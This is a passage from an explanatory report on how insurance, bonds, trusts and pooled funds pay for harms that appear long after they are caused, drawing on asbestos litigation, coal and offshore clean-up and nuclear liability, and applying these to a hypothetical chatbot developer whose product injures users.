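### Which years count for a slow injury

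A typical occurrence policy covers bodily injury that happens "during the policy period". It is easy to tell when an injury from a car crash happened, but an asbestos disease develops over decades, and the company may have had several insurers in that time. US courts developed four rules for deciding which policies apply. The table applies them to the chatbot user, assuming medical evidence can show that his illness began in 2029, two years before anyone noticed it.

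| Rule | What must happen during the policy year | Policies that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The victim is in contact with the product | 2026 to 2028 |
| Manifestation | The disease appears | 2031 |
| Injury-in-fact | The victim is really injured, even if nobody knows | 2029 to 2031 |
| Continuous trigger | Any part of the process, from first exposure to the disease's appearance | 2026 to 2031 |

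The continuous trigger comes from *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America*, a 1981 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Keene had made insulation containing asbestos between 1948 and 1972 and faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. The four insurers that had sold it policies between 1961 and 1980 each refused to pay or agreed to pay only part of the costs.

Three of the insurers argued for manifestation. The court objected that insurers had largely stopped selling adequate asbestos cover by about 1976, when the danger was widely known. That rule would have left Keene uninsured for thousands of people who had already breathed the fibres but would fall ill after that date. The fourth insurer, Hartford, argued for exposure. Under that rule, Keene would have had no cover for a disease that appeared while it was insured but came from dust breathed before it bought any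 insurance.

The D.C. Circuit thought either result would defeat the purpose of buying insurance, which was to be free of liability for injuries that Keene could not have known about. It therefore held that a policy applies if, during its term, the victim breathed in asbestos, had fibres in the lungs or became visibly ill. Coverage Opinions' retrospective, *Happy 40th B-day To Keene*, credits the ruling with letting companies use policies that had expired long ago.

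Other courts disagreed. A federal appeals court in Ohio adopted the exposure rule in 1980. In *Eagle-Picher Industries Inc v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), reproduced by OpenJurist, a court in Boston chose manifestation and dated it from when a doctor could reasonably have diagnosed the disease. The insurers in that case had argued for exposure. Insurers and manufacturers both tended to prefer whichever rule placed the injury in years for which someone else would have to pay. In 1984, an appeals court in New York adopted injury-in-fact in a case about DES and other drugs.

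These rules would be awkward to apply to chatbots. The D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that asbestos fibres keep damaging the lungs after a worker leaves the job. A chatbot leaves nothing in the body, so an insurer could argue that no injury took place between the last conversation and the illness. Many US courts also hold that purely emotional harm is not a "bodily injury". The rules are easier to apply to security flaws. If a programmer leaves one in a clinic's software in 2026 and a thief uses it to destroy files in 2032, the damage normally counts as happening in 2032.

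### Dividing the bill between insurers

When several policies apply, a court must decide how much each insurer owes. Suppose the continuous trigger applies and the man wins $600,000. The developer had insurer A in 2026 and 2027, insurer B in 2028 and 2029, and no insurance in 2030 and 2031. Each yearly policy has a limit of $1 million, which is the most it will pay.

Under the "all sums" rule, named after a phrase in the policies, the developer can collect the whole $600,000 from any policy that applies. If it chooses one of A's policies, A can ask B to contribute, and they might pay $300,000 each. Under pro rata allocation by time, the court divides the loss evenly over the six years of the injury, or $100,000 a year, and the developer has to pay for the years when it had no insurance.

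| Who pays | All sums | Pro rata |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Insurer B | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $200,000 |

If the developer is bankrupt, the man receives the full $600,000 under all sums but may get only $400,000 under pro rata. If insurer B has also failed, insurer A still owes the full amount under all sums, but only $200,000 under pro rata. All sums is much better for victims of late harm because one solvent insurer can be enough to pay the whole claim.

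In *Keene*, Hartford argued that the all-sums rule would give Keene insurance it had never paid for and make one year of cover worth as much as many. The D.C. Circuit replied that each policy required the insurer to pay the whole liability and had no term reducing the payment when part of an injury fell outside the policy period. A company with more years of cover would also have fewer injuries that fell outside all its policies. Judge Patricia Wald agreed with the continuous trigger but thought Keene should pay for its uninsured years, since the court had defined the injury as lasting through them. The majority called her view reasonable but found no basis for it in the contracts. Layton preferred Wald's theory in *Manifestation*, a critique of the Boston ruling.

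All sums can pay a policyholder less than pro rata does. The D.C. Circuit let Keene use only one policy's limit for each injury. If the man's loss were $3 million, the developer would collect $1 million under that rule but $2 million under pro rata, because each of the four insured years would bear $500,000. In 2012, California's Supreme Court instead let a policyholder add up the limits of successive policies, which would cover the full $3 million.

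Courts disagree about who should pay for years when a company wanted insurance but nobody would sell it. New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1994 that the company should not have to pay for such years, so in the $600,000 example, A and B would pay $300,000 each. New York's highest court rejected this exception in 2018, reasoning that an insurer should not have to pay for years outside its contract. The difference could matter a lot to AI developers if insurers exclude AI from their policies.

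A victim or company also has to find the old policy. Some companies hire specialists to search archives for proof of insurance from decades earlier. In Britain, insurers set up an office in 2011 to help sick workers trace their former employers' policies. Since 2014, people with mesothelioma who cannot find an employer or insurer to sue have been able to claim from a scheme funded by today's employers' liability insurers. A developer that keeps permanent copies of its insurance policies would spare future claimants most of this search.

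### Reserving for claims nobody has made

An insurer that sells occurrence policies must put money aside for people who have already suffered harm but have not yet claimed. Actuaries call this reserve IBNR, short for "incurred but not reported". They usually estimate it by measuring how much claims from earlier years grew as they aged and assuming that claims from newer years will grow in the same way.

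The table shows an invented insurer's claims at the end of 2025. Each row follows the policies sold in one year, and the figures are the total claims reported so far, in millions of dollars.

| Policy year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 42 | 50 | 55 |
| 2023 | 24 | 46 | 60 | |
| 2024 | 28 | 56 | | |
| 2025 | 30 | | | |

Claims from the three oldest policy years totalled $72 million after one year and $144 million after two. The development factor for the second year is therefore 144 ÷ 72, or 2. The same calculation gives 1.25 for the third year (110 ÷ 88) and 1.1 for the fourth (55 ÷ 50). Assuming that no claims arrive after four years, the forecast for the 2025 policies is

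$$\$30\text{ million} \times 2 \times 1.25 \times 1.1 = \$82.5\text{ million}.$$

People have reported $30 million of this, so the insurer needs another $52.5 million for 2025. Adding $21 million for 2024 and $6 million for 2023 brings the IBNR reserve to $79.5 million.

The result depends heavily on how many years the table covers. If claims from each policy year eventually grow by another 20% after the fourth year, which a four-year table would give no sign of, the insurer needs $135.6 million, or 71% more.

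The method cannot produce a reserve for a new harm with a latency of ten years, because every figure in the table would be zero, and zero multiplied by any development factor is still zero. The insurer also has no older product whose factor it could use. It could instead multiply the number of users by the chance of injury and the cost of each claim. With 2 million users, a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $90,000, the reserve would be $180 million. But if the chance were 1 in 10,000, the reserve would be $18 million, and if it were 1 in 100, $1.8 billion. An insurer could not choose among these figures using the experiments on chatbot users so far.

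Even insurers with decades of data make large mistakes, because juries, lawyers and prices change. US insurers found in 2025 that they had underestimated claims on a broad class of occurrence liability policies by $7.3 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (2026). Much of the shortfall came from policies only a few years old. S&P Global (2026) put that year's losses in a similar category at 68% of premiums, the highest share in 21 years.

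### Insurers' asbestos losses

Insurers had no reason to charge for asbestos disease when they sold most of the policies that later covered it. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) told Congress that mesothelioma typically appears 30 to 40 years after exposure. By the end of 2000, US insurers and reinsurers (which insure other insurers) had paid about $22 billion for asbestos and held about $10 billion in reserves. In 2001 they paid another $1.5 billion but recognised $4.1 billion of new losses. AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, estimated that insurers and reinsurers might have to add $7.6 billion to their reserves in 2002.

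One reason was that lawyers had begun suing many more companies. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, the number of defendants rose from more than 2,000 in one count to 8,400 in a later one. Many of these companies had never made asbestos but had used it or sold products containing it. An insurer that had avoided insuring asbestos manufacturers could still face claims through a customer in another industry.

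AM Best also estimates what asbestos will eventually cost US insurers, including past payments. It raised the estimate by $10 billion to $85 billion in December 2012, according to Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012) and Insurance Insider's *AM Best*, and later by 18% to $100 billion, Out-Law News reported. Insurers were then recognising about $2.1 billion of new losses a year, and Insurance Journal (2016) quoted AM Best as seeing "no way of knowing where the end is".

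The estimate has since stayed at $100 billion. AM Best's *Best's Special Report*, which uses figures to the end of 2024, adds $46 billion for pollution and other environmental claims. Insurers had paid $123 billion of the combined total and held $19 billion in reserves, leaving about $4 billion unfunded. At the current rate of payment, the reserves would last about eight years.

Insurers' new asbestos losses rose by 37% in 2024 to $1.5 billion, the highest level in five years. Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) reports a different count by S&P, in which losses rose by nearly 29% and reserves fell. Stern and Wang (2025), in *Snapshot Of Recent Trends In Asbestos Litigation*, examined the accounts of companies that face asbestos claims. The companies' average cost per resolved claim rose by 191% between 2017 and 2024, while the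 number of new claims stopped falling. Their total spending still fell by 16% in 2024 because they resolved fewer claims.

Travelers, one of the largest US insurers, took a $277 million charge after its yearly asbestos review in 2025, according to *Travelers beats estimates but shares fall 3% on higher asbestos charges*. In its annual report, Travelers (2026) warns that it may owe more than its reserves and cannot reasonably estimate how much more. It lists longer lifespans as one risk, because they give more people time to develop an asbestos disease.

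This record is fairly encouraging for victims. Insurers have paid enormous sums, including money that went into the asbestos trusts, under policies they sold before anyone knew what the claims would cost. But insurance did little to deter the original exposure. Premiums that did not reflect the risk of asbestos disease gave manufacturers no reason to use less asbestos, and most of the exposure had already happened by the time insurers understood the danger.

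### Lloyd's and Equitas

Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, shows what can happen to an insurer's investors. Until the 1990s, most investors at Lloyd's were wealthy individuals, known as Names, who pledged everything they owned to pay claims. They had long regarded this unlimited liability as a theoretical risk, according to The Independent's *Equitas day*.

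A syndicate lasted one year at a time. It normally closed its accounts two years later by paying the next year's syndicate to take over the remaining claims. If the payment was too low to cover them, the new investors had to make up the difference. Someone who joined in 1985 could therefore owe money on a policy that a syndicate had sold to an American manufacturer in the 1950s.

Macken, writing in *Insurance Times*, put the market's losses in the early 1990s at £8.1 billion and attributed them mainly to asbestos, though disasters such as the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire also contributed. The losses ruined some Names, and many accused Lloyd's insiders of hiding the coming asbestos claims from new investors. In 2002 England's Court of Appeal held that Lloyd's had not committed fraud, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *The status of Lloyd's*.

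In 1996 Lloyd's moved nearly all liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurance company, Equitas. Lloyd's existing investors, called Names, had to pay Equitas a final premium, and English courts rejected their challenges to it. According to FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998), the plan was meant to end the lawsuits and "draw a line" under the old losses. New investors could then join Lloyd's without taking on old asbestos claims.

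Equitas still had to guess how many claims would arrive. The Independent's *Equitas sets aside extra £399m to deal with asbestos claims* reports that Equitas had to strengthen its reserves after a review found policies that nobody had realised could face claims. In 2007 a Berkshire Hathaway company agreed to reinsure Equitas up to a fixed limit. A separate company for late AI claims could also keep old claims from scaring off new investors, but it would pay victims only as long as its money lasted. Equitas could call on thousands of Names and later on a very rich reinsurer, while a failed chatbot company may have no such backing.

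### Exclusions and the move to claims-made cover

Insurers responded to these losses by narrowing their policies. From the early 1970s, standard US policies covered pollution only if it was "sudden and accidental", and in the mid-1980s insurers excluded nearly all pollution. Asbestos exclusions spread over the same period, and courts had to interpret them many years later. A 2009 opinion by federal appeals judge Stapleton concerned the asbestos exclusion in $52 million of cover that AstenJohnson, a maker of asbestos felts for the paper industry, had bought in 1981 and 1982.

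An insurer cannot add an exclusion to an occurrence policy that has already expired. Policies from a new product's early years are therefore valuable to later victims, because the insurer may not yet have learned to exclude the harm. But the policyholder's knowledge can defeat the claim. Keene's policies covered only injuries that the company "neither expected nor intended", and the D.C. Circuit did not extend coverage to disease that Keene knew or could have known about when it bought the policy. An AI developer whose internal research predicts that a product will injure users may therefore lose its insurance for those injuries.

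Claims-made policies gave insurers another way to limit their exposure to late claims. Medical malpractice insurers began switching to them in the 1970s, and a standard claims-made form for general business liability followed in 1986. Most general liability policies in the US remained occurrence-based, while claims-made policies became normal for professional mistakes, cyberattacks and technology failures. Much of the insurance that might cover a faulty AI tool is therefore claims-made, the type worst suited to late claims.

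If scientists establish in 2030 that a type of chatbot causes depression, an insurer that sold occurrence policies from 2026 to 2029 remains responsible for injuries in those years. A claims-made insurer can exclude depression at the next renewal, leaving the developer to pay for everyone who falls ill later, including people who have already stopped using the product. In *Keene*, the court refused to let insurers use new knowledge to move a risk they had already covered back to the policyholder, but a claims-made contract allows this at each annual renewal.

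There are still good arguments for claims-made cover. An insurer that can correct its price every year may agree to cover a product it would otherwise refuse. The limits also keep up with inflation better. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $1 million occurrence policy from 2026 will have the buying power of about $480,000 by 2051. The insurer that sold the occurrence policy may also have failed by then. US states have funds that pay some claims against failed insurers, but many cap each payment at around $300,000.

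Medical malpractice insurers have partly solved the problem of late claims. When a doctor dies, becomes disabled or retires under qualifying terms, the insurer typically provides tail cover, for claims reported after the policy ends, at no extra charge. Some policies include about seven years of extra reporting time from the start and then offer the option to buy an unlimited period. Both arrangements secure the cover before the doctor stops paying premiums. A similar term could help people harmed by an AI company that closes, if its insurer had charged for the extra years in advance.

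### What private insurance needs

Insurers can spread losses only if those losses are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million a year and will usually pay close to that. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and a single flaw would harm them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive. Insurers can reduce this risk by setting low coverage limits, buying reinsurance and covering users of different models.

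Insurers also need a rough estimate of how often harm will occur and what each claim will cost. The estimate can be less precise than in car insurance, since insurers often cover unusual risks such as satellites, but a hundredfold range is too wide to set a price that a developer would accept. The harm must also be specific enough for both sides to agree on whether and when it happened. A destroyed file is specific enough and a diagnosed illness may be, but a profession's gradual loss of skill is not.

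The developer usually knows more about its product than the insurer does. If only developers with worrying test results buy cover, an insurer that bases its price on the average developer will lose money. The insurer needs access to those results and the right to charge more for a riskier product. It also needs the developer to bear part of each loss, so that being insured does not make the developer careless.

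Insurance for late harm must also last as long as the harm can take to appear. French construction insurance comes close. Builders must have cover before work starts, and it protects the building's owner against serious defects for ten years, even if the builder stops paying premiums or goes out of business. The cover is tied to the date of the building work, which avoids most disputes over when the damage began. A policy tied to an AI model's release date could do the same.

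French insurers have long experience with building defects such as cracked walls and leaking roofs, and their obligation ends after ten years. An insurer covering a new AI product for 25 years would start with no claims history. It would probably insist on a low limit and a long list of exclusions, and the developer would need other funds to pay for claims that exceeded the limit or were excluded.

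## Bonds and other money set aside in advance

A company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm's expected liability is only $10 million, because it can never pay more than $100 million. If a $30 million precaution would remove the risk entirely, society would gain $70 million on average. But the firm would lose $20 million on average, so it would not take the precaution.

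The standard analysis of this problem is the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It showed that a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause takes too little care and may also enter a business that does more harm than good. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million, and 90% of it would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims.

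Negligence law reduces the problem because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a firm faces $10 million in expected payments and could halve the risk with an $8 million precaution that courts would accept as proper care. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm $5 million, so the firm wouldn't take it. Under negligence, it would save the full $10 million, so the firm would take it. This advantage is weaker for late harm because the firm can't be sure what a court will regard as proper care decades later.

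Shavell compared several remedies. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and set its premiums to match, but if they can't, a fully insured firm may take no care. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that could not pay for the harm they cause, but also some that should be allowed to operate. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars in losses, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. A company willing to pay that $100,000 might not have the $2 million in assets that a regulator requires. Safety rules can force a poor firm to take precautions, but the firm still pays nothing for the harm that occurs despite them.

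Another answer is financial assurance, which regulators demand through bonds and similar arrangements before any harm appears.

### Long delays and small companies

Delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs so that it never pays. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argues that large companies respond to the threat of late claims by handing dangerous tasks to small ones. A small contractor can pay out its profits each year and close before its workers fall ill. The paper estimates that the incentive to escape liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, and links this growth to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

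However, the number of new companies does not show why they entered. Hamilton (2000) found that higher liability can attract small, high-cost firms for another reason when competition is limited and the average damage rises with the industry's output.

Changes in the law that affect only some firms provide better evidence. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel later found that the affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control.

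Texas made the opposite change in 2001, when it required oil and gas drillers to buy cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers charged each driller according to its finances and safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then caused much less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped altogether, but that drilling may have cost society more than it was worth.

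The Texas result is good evidence that some small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their losses. It is weaker evidence about illnesses that take decades to appear, because an insurer can check a driller's record of spills and abandoned wells within a few years.

### Who holds the money

Regulators accept several kinds of financial assurance, and some involve no money at all until something goes wrong.

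| Instrument | Who holds the money | What triggers payment | If the company goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A surety company, among its own assets | The regulator finds that the company has failed to do the work | The surety still owes the agreed sum |
| Letter of credit | A bank, among its own assets | The regulator presents the documents that the letter requires | The bank still owes the agreed sum |
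| Funded trust | A trustee, usually a bank | The regulator approves spending on the work | Other creditors generally cannot take the money |
| Parent guarantee | Nobody sets any aside | The subsidiary fails to do the work | The parent still owes the money, if it is solvent |
| Self-bond | Nobody sets any aside | The company fails to do the work | The regulator has to claim alongside other creditors |

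A surety bond resembles insurance, but the surety can demand its money back from the company after paying a claim. It therefore examines the company's finances before selling the bond, and may ask for collateral if those finances get worse. In coal mining, the regulator may let the surety restore the mined land instead of paying.

Surety bonds and letters of credit can end before the obligation does. US hazardous waste rules therefore require a surety to give 120 days' notice before it cancels. If the company has not found a replacement within 90 days, the regulator can collect. Without such a rule, a surety could cancel just as a company began to fail.

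A funded trust is the safest instrument in a bankruptcy because the money has already left the company, but the trust's investments can lose value. A guarantee from a parent company reduces the advantage of putting a dangerous business in a small subsidiary. The guarantee is much less useful if the parent earns most of its money from the same business, since the parent and subsidiary may fail together.

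A self-bond is a company's promise to pay its own future costs. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) quotes Joe Pizarchik, then head of the federal coal-mining regulator, as saying "There is no money behind that promise". In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said "If the money is gone, the money is gone" to describe the usual result for pollution claims.

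Bankruptcy law can help by putting clean-up ahead of other debts. In 2019, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the estate of Redwater, an insolvent oil company, had to meet its clean-up duties before paying its lenders. This priority gives lenders a reason to check a company's clean-up duties before they lend, but it only helps if the company still has assets to sell.

### How much to set aside

Suppose a company will owe $1 billion in 20 years and can invest money at 4% a year above inflation. The amount it needs today is

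$$\frac{\$1{,}000\text{ million}}{1.04^{20}} \approx \$456\text{ million}.$$

If the fund earns only 2%, the $456 million will grow to $678 million, which is $322 million short of the $1 billion needed. Reaching $1 billion at 2% would have required setting aside $673 million.

Without a bond or other money set aside in advance, payment depends on the company's survival. A company with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a one-in-three chance of failing within 20 years ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$). The risk could easily be higher, because the obligation to pay may itself bankrupt the company.

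Many companies build up a trust gradually instead of funding it all at the start. At a 4% return, 20 yearly payments of $33.6 million would produce $1 billion. But if the company failed after ten payments, the trust would hold $403 million, which would grow to only $597 million by year 20. Paying gradually costs less at first but leaves most of the risk uncovered in the early years. A surety bond could cover the shortfall during those years.

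The $1 billion is also an estimate. The offshore oil regulator gives the probability that each of its estimates will be enough. A P50 estimate has a 50% chance of covering the full cost of removing an installation, so a regulator that demands this amount should expect to be short about half the time. A P70 estimate has a 70% chance of covering the full cost. The regulator's current figures for all US offshore sites are about $35 billion at P50 and $41 billion at P70.

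### Coal mines and the water that comes later

Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide financial assurance before they start digging. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reports $10.2 billion of assurance in 2017. Surety bonds made up 76%, while collateral (such as cash and letters of credit) and self-bonds made up 12% each.

Between July 2007 and June 2016, coal companies forfeited more than 450 of these guarantees because they had not restored the land. The money was enough in about 52% of cases. It was too little in about 22%, so the regulator had to find more money or leave the work unfinished. Regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the other 26%, since restoring a mine can take many years.

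Some mines release acidic, metal-laden water long after they close, and treating it can take decades. Regulators may not approve a mine if they expect it to cause long-term water pollution, so when they do approve one, they assume this treatment won't be needed and leave its cost out of the original bond. By the time the pollution appears, the mine may be near the end of its life and its owner short of money. Officials told GAO that demanding a larger bond at that point could drive the owner into bankruptcy.

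Pennsylvania uses funded trusts to pay for treating water from mines. Pennsylvania DEP's *Bureau of Mining Programs July 23, 2026 Update* (2026) lists about 70 fully funded trusts with $356.9 million, above their combined target of $276.6 million. Another seven had only $56.9 million towards a target of $125 million, and a surplus in one company's trust does not pay for treatment at another company's mine. The fully funded trusts show that investment income can pay for treatment over a very long period if the regulator gets enough money early.

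Self-bonding did worse as the coal industry declined. A company could qualify with a high credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million or US fixed assets of at least $20 million, and could self-bond for up to a quarter of its net worth. But each state looked mainly at mines within its borders and might not know what the company had promised elsewhere. Three of the largest US coal companies had about $2 billion in self-bonds when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put the national total at $3.86 billion, with $2.4 billion of it at bankrupt companies.

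Wyoming found it hard to replace a self-bond late. In 2015 it ordered a company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt first. The state let it keep mining without valid assurance, because closing the mine would have removed the income that might pay for restoration. In return, Wyoming got a high-priority claim to $61 million if the company was liquidated. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement.

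GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, but a spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited any self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. He also warned that ending self-bonds would shift more risk to surety companies. His first point is fair about the outcomes so far, but the state had no secure source of money while it waited for those bankruptcies to end. The federal regulator advised states in 2016 not to accept new self-bonds, but withdrew that advice the following year.

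Virginia banned new self-bonds in 2014 but still accepts old ones from A&G Coal, according to *Reclaiming Coal Mines* by the Virginia Conservation Network, an environmental group. The company must show a net worth of at least $1 million, and its accountant certified in a January 2026 letter that it did (Hamlet CPA Services, 2026). Two months earlier, the Network says, a senior company official had put A&G's debt at $41 million. Both statements could be true if the company owns enough assets, but a net worth of $1 million would not cover the cost of restoring many mines.

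### Pools and concentrated sureties

Some states let coal companies post a bond for less than the full cost of restoration and pay into a shared pool, which covers the difference when a company fails. In West Virginia, company bonds have historically covered 10% of the actual cost, according to West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024). The state's pool has to cover the other 90% from a tax on coal, so its income falls as mines close, just as the black lung fund's does.

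One surety company has also sold 66.9% of West Virginia's coal surety bonds. If several mining companies fail together, that surety might fail too, and the pool would have to cover the payments it owed. A West Virginia Legislature audit criticised the lack of a limit on how much one surety could guarantee. Associated Press' *West Virginia audit* (2021) reports that the state had no known backup plan if the pool ran out of money, and that 70 companies were behind on their contributions. ProPublica's *West Virginians Could Get Stuck Cleaning Up Coal Industry Messes* recounts that auditors and others had been warning about the pool for 40 years.

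### Offshore oil wells

Oil companies must plug offshore wells and remove platforms they no longer use. For years, the US government usually waived the bond meant to cover this work if a company passed a test of financial strength. GAO found that in October 2015 the government held or required about $2.9 billion in financial assurance for $38.2 billion of expected costs, and had waived about $33 billion. By June 2023, it had about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds for costs of $40 billion to $70 billion, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*. More than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue to be plugged or removed.

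Large companies often sell ageing sites to smaller, less experienced ones, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). More than 30 companies with offshore leases have gone bankrupt since 2009. This looks like the pattern Ringleb and Wiggins described, except that a company that sells a well remains responsible for the clean-up duties that built up before the sale. If the buyer fails, the government can make the seller do that work.

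Apache, a large oil company, sold many shallow-water wells in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy in 2013. It had protected itself with a trust, bonds and letters of credit. After Fieldwood went bankrupt, Apache still recorded a $446 million loss in 2021 for costs it expected those protections not to cover.

The main dispute over the rules is whether this chain of earlier owners makes bonds unnecessary. In 2024 the bureau decided to ignore earlier owners when judging whether a company needed extra assurance. A company would be exempt only if it had an investment-grade credit rating or oil and gas reserves worth at least three times its clean-up costs. The bureau expected to collect another $6.9 billion, which would have roughly tripled its supplemental bonds. Several states and industry groups sued.

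In March 2026 the bureau proposed to reverse most of this. A financially strong earlier owner would again be enough to excuse the current one, a lower credit rating would count as strong, and the required sum would fall from the P70 estimate to P50. The bureau estimated the reduction at about $6.2 billion, and it had not yet collected the extra money under the 2024 rule. The public comment period closed on 15 May 2026, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*.

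Supporters of the reversal say taxpayers have hardly ever paid for offshore clean-up. Opportune (2026), a consultancy, calls the number and cost of such cases minuscule and says this is because earlier owners remain liable. IPAA (2026), an oil industry association, and its allies argue that the 2024 rule ignored law that already protected taxpayers. But some major producers backed the 2024 rule, according to E&E News' *Interior proposes rolling back bonding requirements for offshore oil and gas*. They had an obvious reason to, since the current owner's bond would pay before they did.

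The industry's argument is strong for old wells with a rich former owner but fails for wells that never had another owner. The bureau itself attributes a recent rise in losses to such properties. A future fall in oil demand could also weaken the finances of current and former owners at the same time.

The government has also loosened related controls. In June 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would undo higher bonds for drilling on public land (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*). A 2024 rule had raised the minimum bond for a lease from $10,000, set in 1960, to $150,000. In July the department merged its two offshore bureaus, one that sets bonds and one that enforces clean-up. Critics said this reversed reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

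### Hazardous waste sites after closure

Owners of US hazardous waste landfills must normally monitor and maintain them for 30 years after closure, and must show in advance how they will pay for this. They can use a trust, surety bond, letter of credit or insurance policy, or pass a financial test. The buried waste can remain dangerous for much longer than 30 years. Regulators can extend the period, but the owner may resist.

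The financial test has the same weakness as a self-bond. In 2017 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that a company could use the same assets to guarantee work at many sites. The agency lacked good enough information to add up those guarantees. That year the EPA also decided not to introduce new financial assurance rules for metal mines under the law on abandoned toxic sites, and a federal court upheld the decision in 2019.

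Assurance can also be far too small when pollution spreads. Exide, a battery company, recycled lead at a plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles. In 2020 a bankruptcy court let it abandon the plant. California has since committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the clean-up, much of it to remove lead from the soil around nearby homes. The money Exide had set aside covered only a small part of that cost. Engineers can estimate the cost of removing a building fairly well, but it is much harder to estimate in advance the cost of cleaning up dust that has blown into thousands of gardens.

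### Closing down nuclear reactors

Advance funding has a better record in nuclear decommissioning. Reactor owners usually pay into a separate trust while the plant operates, and many collected the money through customers' electricity bills. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum for each reactor and adjusts it for changes in the costs of labour, energy and waste disposal. Owners report on their funds at least every two years and may generally assume future returns of no more than 2% above inflation.

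These checks matter because a trust can quickly become underfunded. After the 2008 financial crisis, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. Most of the plants had years of operation left in which markets could recover or the owner could add money.

The minimum may still be too low. In 2012 GAO compared it with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors and found that it covered 57% to 76% of the expected cost at five of them. Yet closing a reactor is easier to plan for than most late harms, because regulators know where every reactor is, what has to be removed and roughly when it will close.

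### How nuclear operators share one another's losses

A decommissioning trust pays to take a reactor apart but not to compensate people after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to provide for that compensation. The act makes operators buy insurance and share one another's larger losses.

Since January 2024, each large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, at no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, including a small surcharge. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

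If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the operators would share the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The yearly limit would spread the operators' payments over two years.

The act also makes some provision for late harm. If the money might run out, the court's plan for sharing it must allow for injuries that people may discover later. After the most serious accidents, operators cannot argue that victims sued too late if they sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. This rule is much more generous to victims than a fixed cut-off from the date of the accident.

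Price-Anderson leaves operators' capital free until an accident happens. It also gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, although fear of new regulation probably mattered too. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident. No accident has triggered the shared payments, so nobody knows how smoothly operators would pay billions of dollars.

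The main objection is to the liability limit, which lets operators avoid the cost of the worst accidents and so weakens their incentive to prevent them. A careful operator also pays as much per reactor as a careless one. The system also depends on other operators staying in business. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, after the 2011 Fukushima accident, so operators there lost income just as the country needed money for victims. An industry that lost its customers after a scandal would have the same problem.

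### The cost of requiring money in advance

A company cannot invest money elsewhere while it is in a trust. If the company in the earlier example could earn 10% on its own projects, putting $456 million in a trust that earns 4% would cost it about $27 million in forgone returns in the first year. A surety bond ties up less money. A $1 billion bond priced at 2% would cost $20 million a year, but a financially weak company might also have to provide collateral.

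These costs fall hardest on small firms. The Interior Department (2026) estimated that small businesses would have had to provide about $6 billion of the $6.9 billion required by the 2024 offshore rule. It expects the reversal to save the industry about $484 million a year. Shavell (2005) acknowledges in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can wrongly exclude firms with few assets. A new company with a safer product than its established rivals may still be unable to get a bond.

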